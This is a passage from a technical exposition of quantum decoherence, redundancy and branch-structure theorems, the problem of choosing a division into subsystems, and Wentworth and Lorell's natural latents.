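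If a qubit passes intact into one fragment, that fragment is the blanket and the others carry no information about the qubit. If every fragment copies 0 or 1, as in a GHZ state, no blanket is needed. Qi and Ranard also simulated a qubit attached to the end of a chain of seven spins with chaotic dynamics. The best blanket was always the stretch of chain nearest the qubit. This stretch had to grow as the information spread, but the remaining correlations stayed well below the theoretical limit.

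They also give an example in which a blanket is essential. One fragment ends in |0⟩ if the system was 0 and in |+⟩ if it was 1, while a second fragment records whether the system was + or −, with an accuracy of up to 85 per cent. Each fragment's state could come from a measurement of the system, but no single measurement could produce both. The theorem shows that such arrangements, though possible for two fragments, cannot extend across a large environment.

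The factor d⁶ makes the bound useless for large systems. A body of 100 qubits has d = 2¹⁰⁰, and the blanket could be larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Maximal gap between local and global distinguishability of bipartite quantum states* (2021) improves a factor in the proof, which reduces the growth to d⁴, apart from a logarithm, still exponential in the number of particles. Qi and Ranard's other version is more practical. It limits the blanket to (2 ln 2)S|R|/ε² fragments, with S in bits, or about 14,000 for 100 completely random qubits at an error of 0.1. But it guarantees only that someone who measures a fragment and reports the result to a person holding the system could not tell the difference.

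Any subsystem that starts uncorrelated with the rest can serve as the system. But Qi and Ranard point out that the division into subsystems may affect which measurement the theorem picks out. They also note that the theorem applies to the inside of a working quantum computer, which has no classical description.

### Recorded observables

In *Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction*, Riedel (2017) does not choose a system in advance. He assumes only that the world consists of many small sites, such as qubits at fixed places, with a joint state vector |ψ⟩ at one moment.

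Consider an observable on a region F, with one projector P_F for each of its values. Another observable on a separate region F′ records it if, for every value,

P_F|ψ⟩ = P_F′|ψ⟩.

If observables F and F′ on different regions record each other, keeping only the part of the state in which F has a certain value is the same as keeping only the part in which F′ has it. In a GHZ state, for example, projecting any one qubit onto 0 leaves |00…0⟩/√2. Riedel calls a collection of such observables a recorded observable. Its redundancy is the number of regions, and its branches are the vectors P_F|ψ⟩, one for each value of F.

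Several recorded observables are compatible if |ψ⟩ splits into parts in which every record of each observable has a definite value. When such a splitting exists, it is unique and its parts are orthogonal. One would want this from macrostates, since each part would determine the outcome of every experiment and the position of every visible object.

The obstacle is that records of different observables may be in overlapping regions, where their projectors need not commute. Observable a **pair-covers** observable b if a has two records such that every record of b overlaps at least one of them. Riedel limits the overlap by requiring that no observable in a set pair-covers another, and proves that all the observables in such a set are compatible.

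The proof uses only two facts: records of the same observable are interchangeable when they act on |ψ⟩, and projectors on separate regions commute. Let a have records in F and F′, with projectors P, and let b have a record in G, with projectors Q. Since a does not pair-cover b, there is a record of b in some region H that touches neither F nor F′. Then

P_F Q_G|ψ⟩ = P_F Q_H|ψ⟩ = Q_H P_F|ψ⟩ = Q_H P_F′|ψ⟩ = P_F′ Q_H|ψ⟩ = P_F′ Q_G|ψ⟩.

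So one can replace F by any other record of a, even after b's projector has acted. Because b does not pair-cover a, one can choose a record F′ that does not overlap G. P_F′ and Q_G then commute, so P_F Q_G|ψ⟩ = Q_G P_F|ψ⟩, even if F and G overlap. Riedel extends this to any number of observables by induction, and applying the products of projectors to |ψ⟩ gives the joint branches.

Two observables can be compatible even when the first pair-covers the second. This happens, for example, when the first has records in three separate regions and the second has records in two of the same three.

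### When two records are too few

The smallest example of redundancy failing to pick out one set of observables is a pair of qubits in the Bell state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Each qubit records both whether the other is 0 or 1 and whether it is + or −. Both observables have a redundancy of two, and they are incompatible however far apart the qubits are. A third record on a separate qubit prevents this, for the same reason that adding a third system removes the ambiguity about what a measuring device has measured.

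Riedel turns this into a condition that one can check for each observable separately. For a fixed length ℓ, the observable must have records in at least three regions, each less than ℓ across and all more than ℓ apart. A region that small can touch at most one of the three records of another such observable, so two regions can touch at most two. At least one record is always left untouched, so no observable that meets the condition pair-covers another, and all of them are compatible.

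### The Shor code

With larger records, redundancy alone does not pick out one set of observables. The generalised Shor code, which protects quantum information from errors, gives a state in which two incompatible observables each have arbitrarily many records.

Place nine qubits in a grid of three rows and three columns. Let |S₊⟩ be the state in which every row is in (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2, and |S₋⟩ the state in which every row is in (|000⟩ − |111⟩)/√2. The grid as a whole is in the superposition

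0.924|S₊⟩ + 0.383|S₋⟩.

Anyone who holds a complete row can measure its sign. The result is + with probability 85 per cent, and measuring either of the other two rows always gives the same result.

Multiplying out the rows shows that |S₊⟩ contains all eight combinations of rows of 0s and rows of 1s, with equal amplitudes. |S₋⟩ contains the same combinations, but the amplitude is negative when the number of rows of 1s is odd. In the superposition, the even combinations therefore have amplitudes proportional to 0.924 + 0.383, and the odd ones to 0.924 − 0.383. Someone who holds a complete column has one qubit from each row and can count the 1s. The count is even with probability 85 per cent, and again the other two columns always agree.

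The sign and the parity of the count are incompatible. If the holder of a row measures its sign, the grid ends up in |S₊⟩ or |S₋⟩, and in both states even and odd counts are equally likely. The columns still agree afterwards, but on a value unrelated to the original one.

A grid of M rows and M′ columns contains M copies of the sign and M′ copies of the parity, and both numbers can be arbitrarily large. Riedel's theorem does not apply, because every row crosses every column. Riedel regards the example as unnatural because the records must get longer as their number grows, and each one is delicate. Losing a single qubit from a row destroys that row's copy of the sign, whereas a photograph with a few missing pixels still shows its subject.

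The grid also shows how little the general theorems guarantee in such cases. Suppose the system is the qubit that the code protects, and the environment is the grid. Qi and Ranard's blanket can then be a single column. Every row includes a qubit in that column, so the qubits outside it contain no complete row and can reveal only the parity. The theorem still holds, because all M copies of the sign overlap the blanket and are therefore exceptions. Brandão and colleagues' version for groups of fragments covers most groups of a given size, but hardly any randomly chosen group contains a complete row or column, so the groups that do can be among its exceptions.

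The nine-qubit grid also shows an error in Riedel's corollary. The corollary allows each record to fill a sphere of radius ℓ, but its proof assumes a diameter of at most ℓ. If neighbouring qubits are ℓ apart, each row is 2ℓ long and fits inside a sphere of radius ℓ, and the rows are ℓ apart. The same is true of the columns. Both observables then satisfy the condition as stated, although they are incompatible. Limiting the diameter to ℓ excludes this case.

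### Why a length has to be supplied

The length ℓ is an extra ingredient, and Riedel shows that no condition on the mere shape and arrangement of the records could replace it. Suppose a thousand qubits in a cluster one millimetre across are in a superposition of all 0s and all 1s. Each qubit in the cluster then records whether they are 0 or 1. The sign between the two parts is a property of the cluster as a whole, and other clusters a metre away can record it. The state is

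[(|00…0⟩ + |11…1⟩)|+⟩|+⟩⋯ + (|00…0⟩ − |11…1⟩)|−⟩|−⟩⋯],

up to a numerical factor, where each |+⟩ or |−⟩ is the state of a distant cluster.

Here 0/1 has a thousand small records close together, and the sign has large records far apart. If ℓ is much smaller than the spacing of the qubits, only the 0/1 observable qualifies. If ℓ is a centimetre, only the sign qualifies, because all the 0/1 records are within a millimetre of each other. One can repeat the construction for any layout of records by hiding an incompatible observable in an enlarged copy of that layout. So the state alone does not determine which observable defines the branches, and one must also specify how large a record can be.

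Riedel suggests that the length ℓ might come from a correlation length of the state itself, or from the largest distance over which realistic observers can make measurements. He also suggests, half-jokingly, 20 centimetres, which would select the observables that several human brains could record. The second and third options depend on observers. The first does not, but nobody has shown that it works in general. For everyday objects the choice may hardly matter, because their records are so numerous that a wide range of lengths would probably select the same observables.

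The theorem also requires perfect records, and Riedel did not show that the branches survive small errors. Ollivier (2022), in *Emergence of Objectivity for Quantum Many-Body Systems*, extends the result to mixed states, generalised measurements and imperfect records, but requires a further condition on the state and the measurements. The theorem also applies to the state at a single moment. A GHZ state of three qubits has enough records to satisfy it, although a laboratory could easily reverse the process that made the state.

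### Branches that are hard to reunite

Part of the problem is that calling something a "record" doesn't specify how difficult it is to undo. Some physicists therefore define branches by how difficult they are to recombine. Touil, Anza and colleagues show in *Branching States as The Emergent Structure of a Quantum Universe* what such branches should look like when the system is already given. If the joint state of system and environment is pure and there is no discord, it must consist of branches. If the discord is small and decoherence is good, the joint state must be close to such a state, with little entanglement inside each branch. It is harder to find the branches when the system isn't specified in advance.

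Quantum circuit complexity measures effort as the smallest number of elementary gates, operations on one or two qubits, needed to accomplish a task. Taylor and McCulloch (2023), in *Wavefunction branching*, compare telling two orthogonal states |a⟩ and |b⟩ apart with detecting interference between them. Detecting interference takes almost exactly as many gates as swapping the states, by a theorem of Scott Aaronson, Yosi Atia and Leonard Susskind. In their example, it is easy to find out whether a cat is alive or dead, and much harder to turn a dead cat into a live one.

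More precisely, the distinguishability complexity C_D is the smallest number of gates in any operation U with

|⟨a|U|a⟩ − ⟨b|U|b⟩| ≥ 2(1 − ε),

and the interference complexity C_I is the smallest number with

|⟨a|U|b⟩| + |⟨b|U|a⟩| ≥ 2ε,

where ε is small. The two thresholds are deliberately unequal. Telling the states apart must work almost perfectly, while even a faint trace of interference counts. The states are good branches if C_I − C_D is much greater than 1.

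| Superposition | Gates to distinguish | Gates to interfere | Good branches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHZ state of N qubits | 1 | about N | Borderline |
| N qubits all 0, or in a random state | A few | Exponential in N | Yes |
| Two different random circuits, each D layers deep | About DN | About 2DN | Yes, if DN is large |
| Signs in a Shor code with 100 rows of 3 | 3 | 100 | Yes |
| Signs in a Shor code with 10 rows of 10 | 10 | 10 | No |

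The GHZ state is borderline because flipping every qubit takes many gates but only very simple ones. For the Shor code, the criterion can choose between the signs and the parities, which redundancy could not. With 100 rows of 3, the signs are good branches and the parities are not, while with 3 rows of 100 it is the other way round. A square grid has no good branches. This fits the code's purpose of protecting the relative phase, since in good branches a few stray gates are enough to scramble the phase, while reading it takes a great many.

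Taylor and McCulloch argue that good branches remain separate. Under chaotic evolution, an operation that works now generally becomes more complex later, and the complexity of complicated operations grows at least as fast as that of simple ones. Their argument relies on a conjecture, the second law of quantum complexity, and on heuristic arguments about random circuits. Conserved quantities strengthen the effect for a clearer reason. An operation that distinguishes two energies commutes with the evolution, so it works equally well at any later time, and C_D stays low. The same operation cannot turn one energy into the other, so it doesn't stop C_I from growing. Superpositions of very different energies should therefore split into branches, as should superpositions of different values of the slowly changing densities that define a quasiclassical realm. This means near-conservation matters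 for defining branches as well as for prediction.

Whether interference can be observed in practice also depends on how well the observer can correct errors. Frequent and accurate error correction could protect the phase of a Shor code with 100 rows of 3 while someone measured it. The ordinary definition assumes that no such intervention takes place, so Taylor and McCulloch define a stronger class, in which C_I exceeds an exponential function of C_D whose rate depends on the lowest noise anyone can achieve. They expect even careful error correction to fail for this class.

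### Two good decompositions of one state

Taylor and McCulloch had hoped that all good decompositions of a state would fit together, and found that they do not. Start with a Bell pair, keep one qubit isolated, and let the other interact with a large environment until its information is thoroughly scrambled. The result is

(|0⟩|η₀⟩ + |1⟩|η₁⟩)/√2 = (|+⟩|η₊⟩ + |−⟩|η₋⟩)/√2,

where the η states are complicated states of the environment. One gate on the isolated qubit distinguishes the two parts in the first form, and one gate does the same in the second. Interference requires swapping the complicated states, which is very hard in both cases. Both forms are therefore good branch decompositions, and no finer decomposition contains them both.

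This problem arises from dropping redundancy. The only accessible record is the isolated qubit, so the ambiguity is the same as the Bell state's. Requiring several records would remove this case, and Taylor and McCulloch consider adding such a requirement. By their account, Riedel has since argued against it because branches with redundant records probably cannot absorb enough entanglement to explain the classical world. He prefers branches that single out subspaces rather than individual states. That seems reasonable in this example, since the isolated qubit still works as a qubit and there is no classical fact about whether it is 0 or +.

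### Weingarten's minimum

Don Weingarten's definition avoids the ambiguity by construction. As Riedel (2025), in *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!*, sets it out, one considers every way of splitting the state into orthogonal parts ψᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, and chooses the one that minimises

Σ pᵢ [C(ψᵢ)² − b ln pᵢ].

C(ψᵢ) is the complexity of turning the vacuum, the state of empty space, into ψᵢ, and b is a free parameter. The first term favours many simple branches, and the second, b times the entropy of the probabilities, favours few. Suppose a state has a complexity of 100 and splits into two equally likely parts, each with a complexity of 90. The sum is 10,000 for the whole and 8,100 + 0.69b for the parts, so the state branches only if b is below about 2,700.

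The parameter b again sets a length scale. In Weingarten's examples, b must behave like a volume for the definition to make sense in continuous space. A GHZ state then branches once its parts are further apart than the corresponding length. Correlations within a branch probably cannot extend much further than this either, which may conflict with experiments that observe interference over long distances.

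Riedel thinks Taylor and McCulloch's criterion is better motivated physically, but finds it disconcerting that their decomposition is not even approximately unique. He accepts that Weingarten's is unique and exact, but doubts that it is right, because minimising a quantity always produces a precise answer, whereas decoherence happens smoothly, with interference fading exponentially and no sharp moment of branching. A larger b also does not seem to simply merge fine branches into coarser ones, although one might expect it to.

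Riedel tests a definition by asking whether one could write a computer program that takes the wavefunction of all the atoms in a room, with no hint about which of them belong to a coffee cup, and returns the branches. The branches should divide over time like a tree, have nearly definite values of quantities such as local densities, behave like alternatives that no feasible measurement can make interfere, and contain only limited entanglement. He judges that his 2017 theorem probably fails the requirements of tree structure and limited entanglement. It is unknown whether either complexity definition reproduces the decoherence of fluid variables, and complexity is generally infeasible to compute. Both definitions also take the local sites as given, since otherwise nothing would determine which gates are elementary.

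## The division of the world into subsystems

Pointer states require a system and an environment, redundancy also requires fragments of the environment, and even the definitions of branches that start from a bare wavefunction require local sites. If physicists choose these parts by looking at the objects around them, then deriving classical objects from the parts is circular. Zurek openly assumes that systems exist. Fields (2010), in *Classical system boundaries cannot be determined within quantum Darwinism*, quotes this axiom and Zurek's remark that a compelling explanation of what systems are "would undoubtedly be most useful". According to *Quantum Darwinism and Envariance*, the problems of interpreting quantum theory do not arise in a universe without subsystems. That is a reason to assume some division, but not any particular one.

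### The charge of circularity

Kastner (2014), in *'Einselection' of Pointer Observables*, compares decoherence with Boltzmann's attempt to derive the growth of entropy from reversible mechanics. Boltzmann's proof assumed that molecules are uncorrelated before they collide, which already distinguishes past from future. Kastner argues that decoherence theorists make a similar assumption when they start with an environment of separate parts in random, uncorrelated states. She holds that if the universe has a single state vector that never collapses, everything is always entangled and the theory provides no such environment.

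Random phases turn out not to matter in the model she discusses, Zurek's system qubit surrounded by n others. Her formula for the factor that multiplies the system's off-diagonal entry is

z(t) = Π [cos 2gⱼt + i(|αⱼ|² − |βⱼ|²) sin 2gⱼt],

where gⱼ is the coupling of the jth environment qubit, and αⱼ and βⱼ are its starting amplitudes. Only the squared magnitudes of the amplitudes appear, so their phases can be anything. Nor do the couplings have to be random, because equal couplings also suppress interference and varied ones only postpone its return.

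Correlations within the environment can affect decoherence. If a thousand environment qubits with the same coupling g start in a GHZ state, the decoherence factor becomes cos(2000gt), and interference returns a thousand times sooner than it does for unentangled qubits. But this state is exceptional, since a randomly chosen entangled state of the environment decoheres the system about as well as an unentangled one. *Interpretation Neutrality in the Classical Domain of Quantum Theory* (2015) contains a similar reply to Kastner, that decoherence also occurs when the system and environment are already entangled.

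Some condition on the initial state is still necessary, since exactly reversing a decohered state would bring the interference back. Decoherence theorists can appeal to a special initial condition, because some possible universal wavefunctions have much less entanglement than others. Kastner thinks that Boltzmann's defenders can make this appeal but decoherence theorists cannot, because their initial condition is a single universal wavefunction. This doesn't follow, since that wavefunction could be one of the less entangled ones. Carroll and Singh (2020), in *Quantum Mereology*, identify the low entropy of the early universe with a lack of entanglement.

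The part of Kastner's charge that survives concerns the division itself, because "little entanglement" is undefined until the universe is divided into subsystems. She suggests collapse as a remedy but acknowledges that a collapse account would also need an observer-independent definition of the systems involved.

*Quantum Darwinism requires an extra-theoretical assumption of encoding redundancy* (Fields, 2010) raises a different objection, that observers may be unable to establish whether their records come from the same system. In its example, two observers read separate instruments and both see a 5. The instruments may have recorded the same system, but one may instead be responding to a different system, or to an unseen technician who happens to be calibrating it with a 5. The observers could trace the wires back, but to be certain they would have to interact with the system itself, which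 would disturb it and spoil the redundancy.

The argument correctly rules out certainty, but observers rarely need it. If the reading changes twenty times and the ten-valued instruments agree every time, the probability that they agree by chance is 10⁻²⁰. They could still agree because of a common cause other than the supposed system, such as a faulty device that feeds both. But this objection doesn't affect Gu's shared facts or Riedel's recorded observables, which do not require anyone to identify a system behind the records.

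Fields's second example is a mole of gold atoms in visible light. We cannot calculate the pointer states just by knowing that the atoms are the system and the light is the environment, because the atoms could be a thin gas or a solid block. Fields lists four kinds of information that would distinguish these cases: the system's initial state, the details of its internal energy, the details of its interaction with the light, or a boundary in space that encloses it. Observers who only detect scattered light cannot obtain the first three without already making substantial assumptions, and the fourth is classical. Real calculations use such a boundary. Riedel and Zurek, for instance, model a dust grain as a sphere with a given permittivity and centre of mass.

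The example shows that models of scattered light assume that compact objects exist and explain only how information about their positions spreads. It does not show that the classical boundary has to come from observers, because the initial state and the interactions are facts about the gold whether or not anyone knows them.

### One state, two divisions

Physicists call a division of Hilbert space into subsystems a tensor-product structure. Two qubits are enough to show how much depends on it. They have four Bell states, (|00⟩ ± |11⟩)/√2 and (|01⟩ ± |10⟩)/√2, and all four are maximally entangled. Two yes-or-no questions identify each of them: whether the qubits match, and whether the sign is plus or minus. Zanardi, Lidar and Lloyd, in *Quantum tensor product structures are observable-induced*, treat the two answers as two new qubits. The first Bell state then becomes

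(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 = |match⟩|plus⟩,

which is a product state with no entanglement at all.

The reverse also happens. The state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)|0⟩/√2 is a product of the original qubits, but in terms of the new ones it is

½[|match⟩(|plus⟩ + |minus⟩) + |differ⟩(|plus⟩ − |minus⟩)],

which is maximally entangled. Not every product changes: |00⟩ is also a product of the new qubits, although Zanardi and colleagues list it among the states that become entangled. Operations change character too. Swapping the original qubits creates no entanglement between them. On the new qubits, the same swap reverses the sign of |differ⟩|minus⟩ and leaves the other three states alone, which is an operation that can entangle them.

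Zanardi and colleagues conclude that the available interactions and measurements determine the subsystems. They require one set of controllable observables for each subsystem. Observables from different sets must commute, so that operating on one subsystem leaves the others unaffected, and together the sets must generate every observable of the whole system. The subsystems need not be separate objects. One example divides a group of spins into their collective spin and the degrees of freedom that rearrangements of the spins act on. The kicked top's internal environment came from the same kind of division.

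If "available" means available to an experimenter, entanglement, decoherence and redundancy all depend on the experimenter's equipment. In some quantum-dot devices, for example, it is easier to control the interaction between two electron spins than either spin alone. But nature also limits which interactions exist, and the Hamiltonian describes them, so several physicists have tried to derive the division from it.

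### Locality from the energy levels

Without a choice of basis, the only information in a Hamiltonian is its spectrum, the list of its energy levels. In *Locality from the Spectrum*, Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017) ask whether this list determines a division of the world into subsystems that each interact directly with few others.

Most lists of energy levels do not allow a division into subsystems with only local interactions. Ten qubits have 1,024 energy levels, but a Hamiltonian with only single-qubit and pairwise terms has 1 + 30 + 405 = 436 adjustable numbers. These are too few to produce every possible list of levels, so a randomly chosen Hamiltonian with 1,024 levels almost certainly has no division into ten qubits with only pairwise interactions. It is therefore a substantial fact about our world's Hamiltonian that it has a local description.

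Cotler and colleagues argue that if a local division into subsystems exists, it is generally unique. They prove that if one Hamiltonian in a given class has only one local description, then so do almost all the others in that class. The main idea is that a second local description close to the first exists only where a certain polynomial in the Hamiltonian's coefficients is zero, and a polynomial that is nonzero somewhere is nonzero almost everywhere. They then searched numerically for suitable examples. For ten qubits with pairwise interactions, they showed that almost all Hamiltonians have at most a finite number of alternative local descriptions. For rings of six qubits with identical couplings between neighbours, they ran 1,000 random searches, and every one led back to the original Hamiltonian or a trivial relabelling of it.

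There are well-known exceptions. In the one-dimensional Ising model, a row of spins sits in a magnetic field, and each spin interacts with its neighbours. We can define new spins whose values depend on whether two neighbouring old spins match. Apart from terms at the ends, the Hamiltonian has the same form in the new spins, with the field and the interaction swapped. Both descriptions are local, although a measurement on one new spin may involve a long row of old ones.

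The results apply to finite systems with exactly local interactions. Fermions and gauge fields do not divide into ordinary subsystems, and Cotler and colleagues suggest replacing subsystems with a rule that assigns a set of observables to each region of space. They leave open whether their results still hold under that replacement. Even for ordinary spins, finding the local division from a list of energies seems impractical for all but the smallest systems.

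They prefer local divisions partly because, in a division with non-local interactions, an observer confined to a few parts would quickly become spread over all of them. Locality alone may not protect the observer, since strong and chaotic local interactions could also entangle it with its surroundings.

### The most classical division

Carroll and Singh look directly for classical behaviour. They consider every way of dividing a Hilbert space into a system and an environment of fixed sizes, and use the form of the interaction in each division to identify a candidate pointer observable. The system starts with a nearly definite value of that observable and no entanglement with the environment, and evolves for a short time. One entropy then measures how entangled the system has become, and another measures how far the observable's value has spread. Carroll and Singh call the larger of the two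 the Schwinger entropy and choose the division that minimizes it.

They tested this on two identical oscillators coupled through their positions. They started from the familiar division, with one oscillator as the system and the other as its environment, then applied random changes to the division and recalculated the entropy. The familiar division had the lowest entropy of those tried, but the search began at the expected answer, so it is a weak test of whether the method would find that answer from a list of energies.

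They also excluded divisions in which the interaction does not dominate, and this matters a great deal. The same oscillators can be described by the sum and the difference of their positions. Since

x₁x₂ = ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²],

the interaction disappears in these variables, and the sum and difference behave as two independent oscillators that never become entangled. Judged by entanglement alone, this division is perfect, yet nothing decoheres in it. *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum* (2024) relies only on minimising the interaction between subsystems, which for these oscillators would select the sum and difference. A criterion for classical subsystems has to require enough interaction to produce records, but not so much that it destroys predictability. How to balance the two is a further choice.

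Even a good criterion may not pick out a single division. Adil, Rudolph and colleagues (2024), in *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds*, search systematically for quasiclassical divisions of a fixed Hamiltonian and allow for several. Carroll and Singh leave open whether the best division remains classical when it is slightly altered. Kushwaha, Loizeau and colleagues (2026), in *Causality from the spectrum*, extend the spectral approach to a more basic structure, the causal order, which determines what events can influence one another. A Hamiltonian otherwise fixes this order in advance.

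### Why the Hamiltonian and state are not enough

Cristi Stoica argues that no such method can give a unique answer that is also physically useful. His general proof is in *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (Stoica, 2022), but two qubits again show the idea. If they start in |++⟩ and interact through a Hamiltonian proportional to ZZ, the product of their 0/1 observables, they are maximally entangled after a certain time. Applying the same evolution to every operator that acts on one qubit alone gives a second division into two qubits.

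The Hamiltonian is still ZZ in the second division, because time evolution commutes with the Hamiltonian that generates it. Any rule that uses only the Hamiltonian must therefore accept both divisions or neither. But the later state is entangled in the first division, while in the second it is |++⟩, which has no entanglement.

Larger systems have many such rivals. For ten qubits, the transformations that leave a Hamiltonian unchanged form a family with at least 1,024 dimensions, while those that leave a given division unchanged form a family with only 31. Stoica adds in *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?* (2024) that a Hamiltonian that did determine a unique division would be useless, because evolution in time would have to preserve the division and so could never entangle the subsystems.

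This is consistent with the result of Cotler and colleagues, who count two divisions as equivalent if the Hamiltonian has the same form in both. As Stoica (2026) points out in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, their result shows that the form of the laws is generically unique. The spectrum can determine that the world consists of spins in a row, each coupled to its neighbours, without determining which operators belong to which spin.

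Rival divisions produced by evolution in time differ only in the date, since evolving the division is equivalent to resetting the clock. But any change in the phases of the energy levels also leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged, and a typical ten-qubit system has 1,024 such phases. One independent combination is an overall phase with no effect, and another is a shift in time. The remaining 1,022 produce different histories, with different patterns of entanglement, from the same Hamiltonian and state vector.

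Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio (2025), in *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory*, answered with an explicit construction that also uses the state |ψ⟩. If all the energies are distinct and |ψ⟩ has a nonzero component in every energy eigenstate, then applying polynomials in the Hamiltonian H to |ψ⟩ produces every vector in the space, so the polynomials can be used to label the vectors. The construction then specifies, for each polynomial, how entangled each subsystem should be in the corresponding vector. At most one division can match all these specifications, because they identify all the product states, and the product states determine the division.

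Stoica accepts that the division is unique but objects to the list. The polynomial 1 is the address of |ψ⟩ itself, so if the same list applies at every moment, |ψ⟩ always has the same amount of entanglement, which contradicts observation. Changing the list with time, or applying it at one special moment and keeping the resulting division, would amount to specifying the division by hand. Almost all possible lists also match no division. Stoica compares the method to fixing the electron's mass by hand and then claiming that it emerged.

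The objection seems decisive against the claim that the division follows from the Hamiltonian and state alone, but it does not make the division subjective. Stoica concludes that the physical meaning of the operators belongs among the postulates of quantum theory, alongside the state and the Hamiltonian. On that view, which operators represent the spin of a particular electron is a physical fact that the theory must include, not an observer's choice.

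### Starting from space

Spatial locality is the postulate that assumes the least. Physicists can specify which operators belong to which small regions of space, and assume that only nearby regions interact directly, without mentioning any object, measuring device or pointer variable. Every successful theory of matter already includes this structure, so deriving classical objects from it isn't circular. Riedel thinks that locality is enough to define an almost unique division of the wavefunction into branches, although his theorem also needs a length scale. The fine details of the regions probably matter little. Riedel notes that in definitions based on complexity, many different choices of elementary operations at very short distances become equivalent at larger ones.

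Locality may not be exact. Cotler and colleagues discuss theories of quantum gravity in which the division into regions of space makes sense only for some states. For example, a state that contains a black hole has different local parts from a state of nearly empty space. This hardly matters for objects like tables and dust grains.

The larger omission is that a list of small regions contains no objects such as tables. The obvious macroscopic subsystems also do not last. Suppose a block of ice drifts on a lake in winter. Its position and orientation are good variables because they obey simple laws and light records them redundantly. When the block melts in spring, it no longer has an orientation, and the density and flow of the water in each part of the lake become the useful variables. No permanent division into "the block" and "the rest" describes both seasons well, although the local sites,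 the atoms and the Hamiltonian stay the same.

Averages of conserved quantities over cells of space cover both cases, since the ice and the water each have a density and a momentum at every place. But Riedel points out that the best choice of variables and the right amount of detail change with conditions, for example as the universe cools. The choice becomes more delicate in an isolated system approaching equilibrium, because more detailed histories begin to interfere sooner. Gell-Mann and Hartle allow histories whose questions depend on earlier events, and these can accommodate the changes once somebody has specified them. Nobody has a systematic rule for specifying the changes, so physicists rely on their expertise, case by case.

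## Natural latents and their quantum counterpart

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that very different minds, including people from different cultures and AI systems, will settle on roughly the same concepts if they learn about the same environment. On this view, when physicists stop using the orientation of an ice block and start using the density and flow of the meltwater, the change is due more to the lake than to their training. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) offers some evidence for the hypothesis. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the candidate meanings before they heard it. Neural networks contain many structures that people can interpret, and engineers can merge parts of different networks. The evidence from networks is weaker than it looks, because most of them learn from text and pictures that people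 made.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the point that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal variables. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask what would guarantee that a variable in one model has a counterpart in the other.

### Two conditions

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a clerk uses a roll of red tickets or blue ones. The clerk tears off two tickets and stamps a random digit on each. The tickets are the observables, X₁ and X₂. A latent, Λ, is a variable that a model uses to explain the observables, and the colour of the roll is one.

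A latent mediates between the observables if they are independent once its value is known:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ).

A latent is redundant if each observable determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which one can read from any small patch of the frame. They call a latent natural if it both mediates and is redundant. The colour of the roll is natural, because either ticket shows it and the two digits are independent. The colour together with the first digit mediates but isn't redundant. A constant is redundant but doesn't mediate, because the tickets always match in colour.

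Real cases meet the conditions only approximately. The error in redundancy is H(Λ|Xᵢ), the entropy Λ still has when Xᵢ is known. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in mediation by comparing probability distributions. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* uses an equivalent measure, the mutual information I(X₁;X₂|Λ), which is the information the observables still share when Λ is known.

### A mediator determines every redundant variable

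Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that if Λ mediates between the observables and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. Suppose some value of Λ left open whether Λ′ was red or blue. The observables are independent given Λ, so X₁ would sometimes indicate red while X₂ indicated blue. But because Λ′ is redundant, X₁ and X₂ always indicate the same value of Λ′, so each value of Λ must allow only one.

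The approximate version adds up the errors:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose unknown bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. The first batch determines its own majority, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Wentworth and Lorell at first use the larger redundancy error for both batches, in which case the theorem shows that the bias determines the majority to within 0.12 bits. Since the error for the first batch is zero, the bound can be lowered to 0.058 bits.

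Three corollaries follow. A natural latent is a function of every other mediator, so it is the smallest variable that accounts for the correlation. Every other redundant variable is a function of it, so it is also the largest variable that one can read from each observable. Any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so the natural latent is unique up to relabelling.

In the coin example, neither the majority nor the bias is a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and 2.9 of those bits remain once the majority is known, so the majority is a poor mediator. The bias mediates perfectly, but one batch determines it only to within a range. A second batch narrows that range by a factor of √2, which adds half a bit of information about the bias.

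That half bit matters less when the observables share more information. Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and their average energy determines the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. A second cubic millimetre elsewhere in the container gives the same temperature. Given the temperature, the detailed states of the two samples are nearly independent, which Wentworth and Lorell attribute to chaos. If the temperature could initially have been anywhere within a hundred-degree range, the samples share about 23 bits, compared with the half-bit discrepancy.

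A natural latent can also connect a system's states at different times. Suppose someone in a house with two rooms, each with two chairs, picks a chair in the same room at random every minute but changes rooms only about once in 10,000 minutes. After 100 minutes, their chair does not depend on where in the room they started, but they are in the same room with 99 per cent probability. The starting room therefore mediates exactly between the first chair and the later one, and its redundancy error is only 0.08 bits. Wentworth and Lorell expect the same of any random process in which one component hardly changes while the rest is thoroughly mixed. The slowly changing densities that define a quasiclassical realm are such components.

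### Translating between two models

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who reason with probabilities. The agents agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂ and make the same predictions about them, and each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

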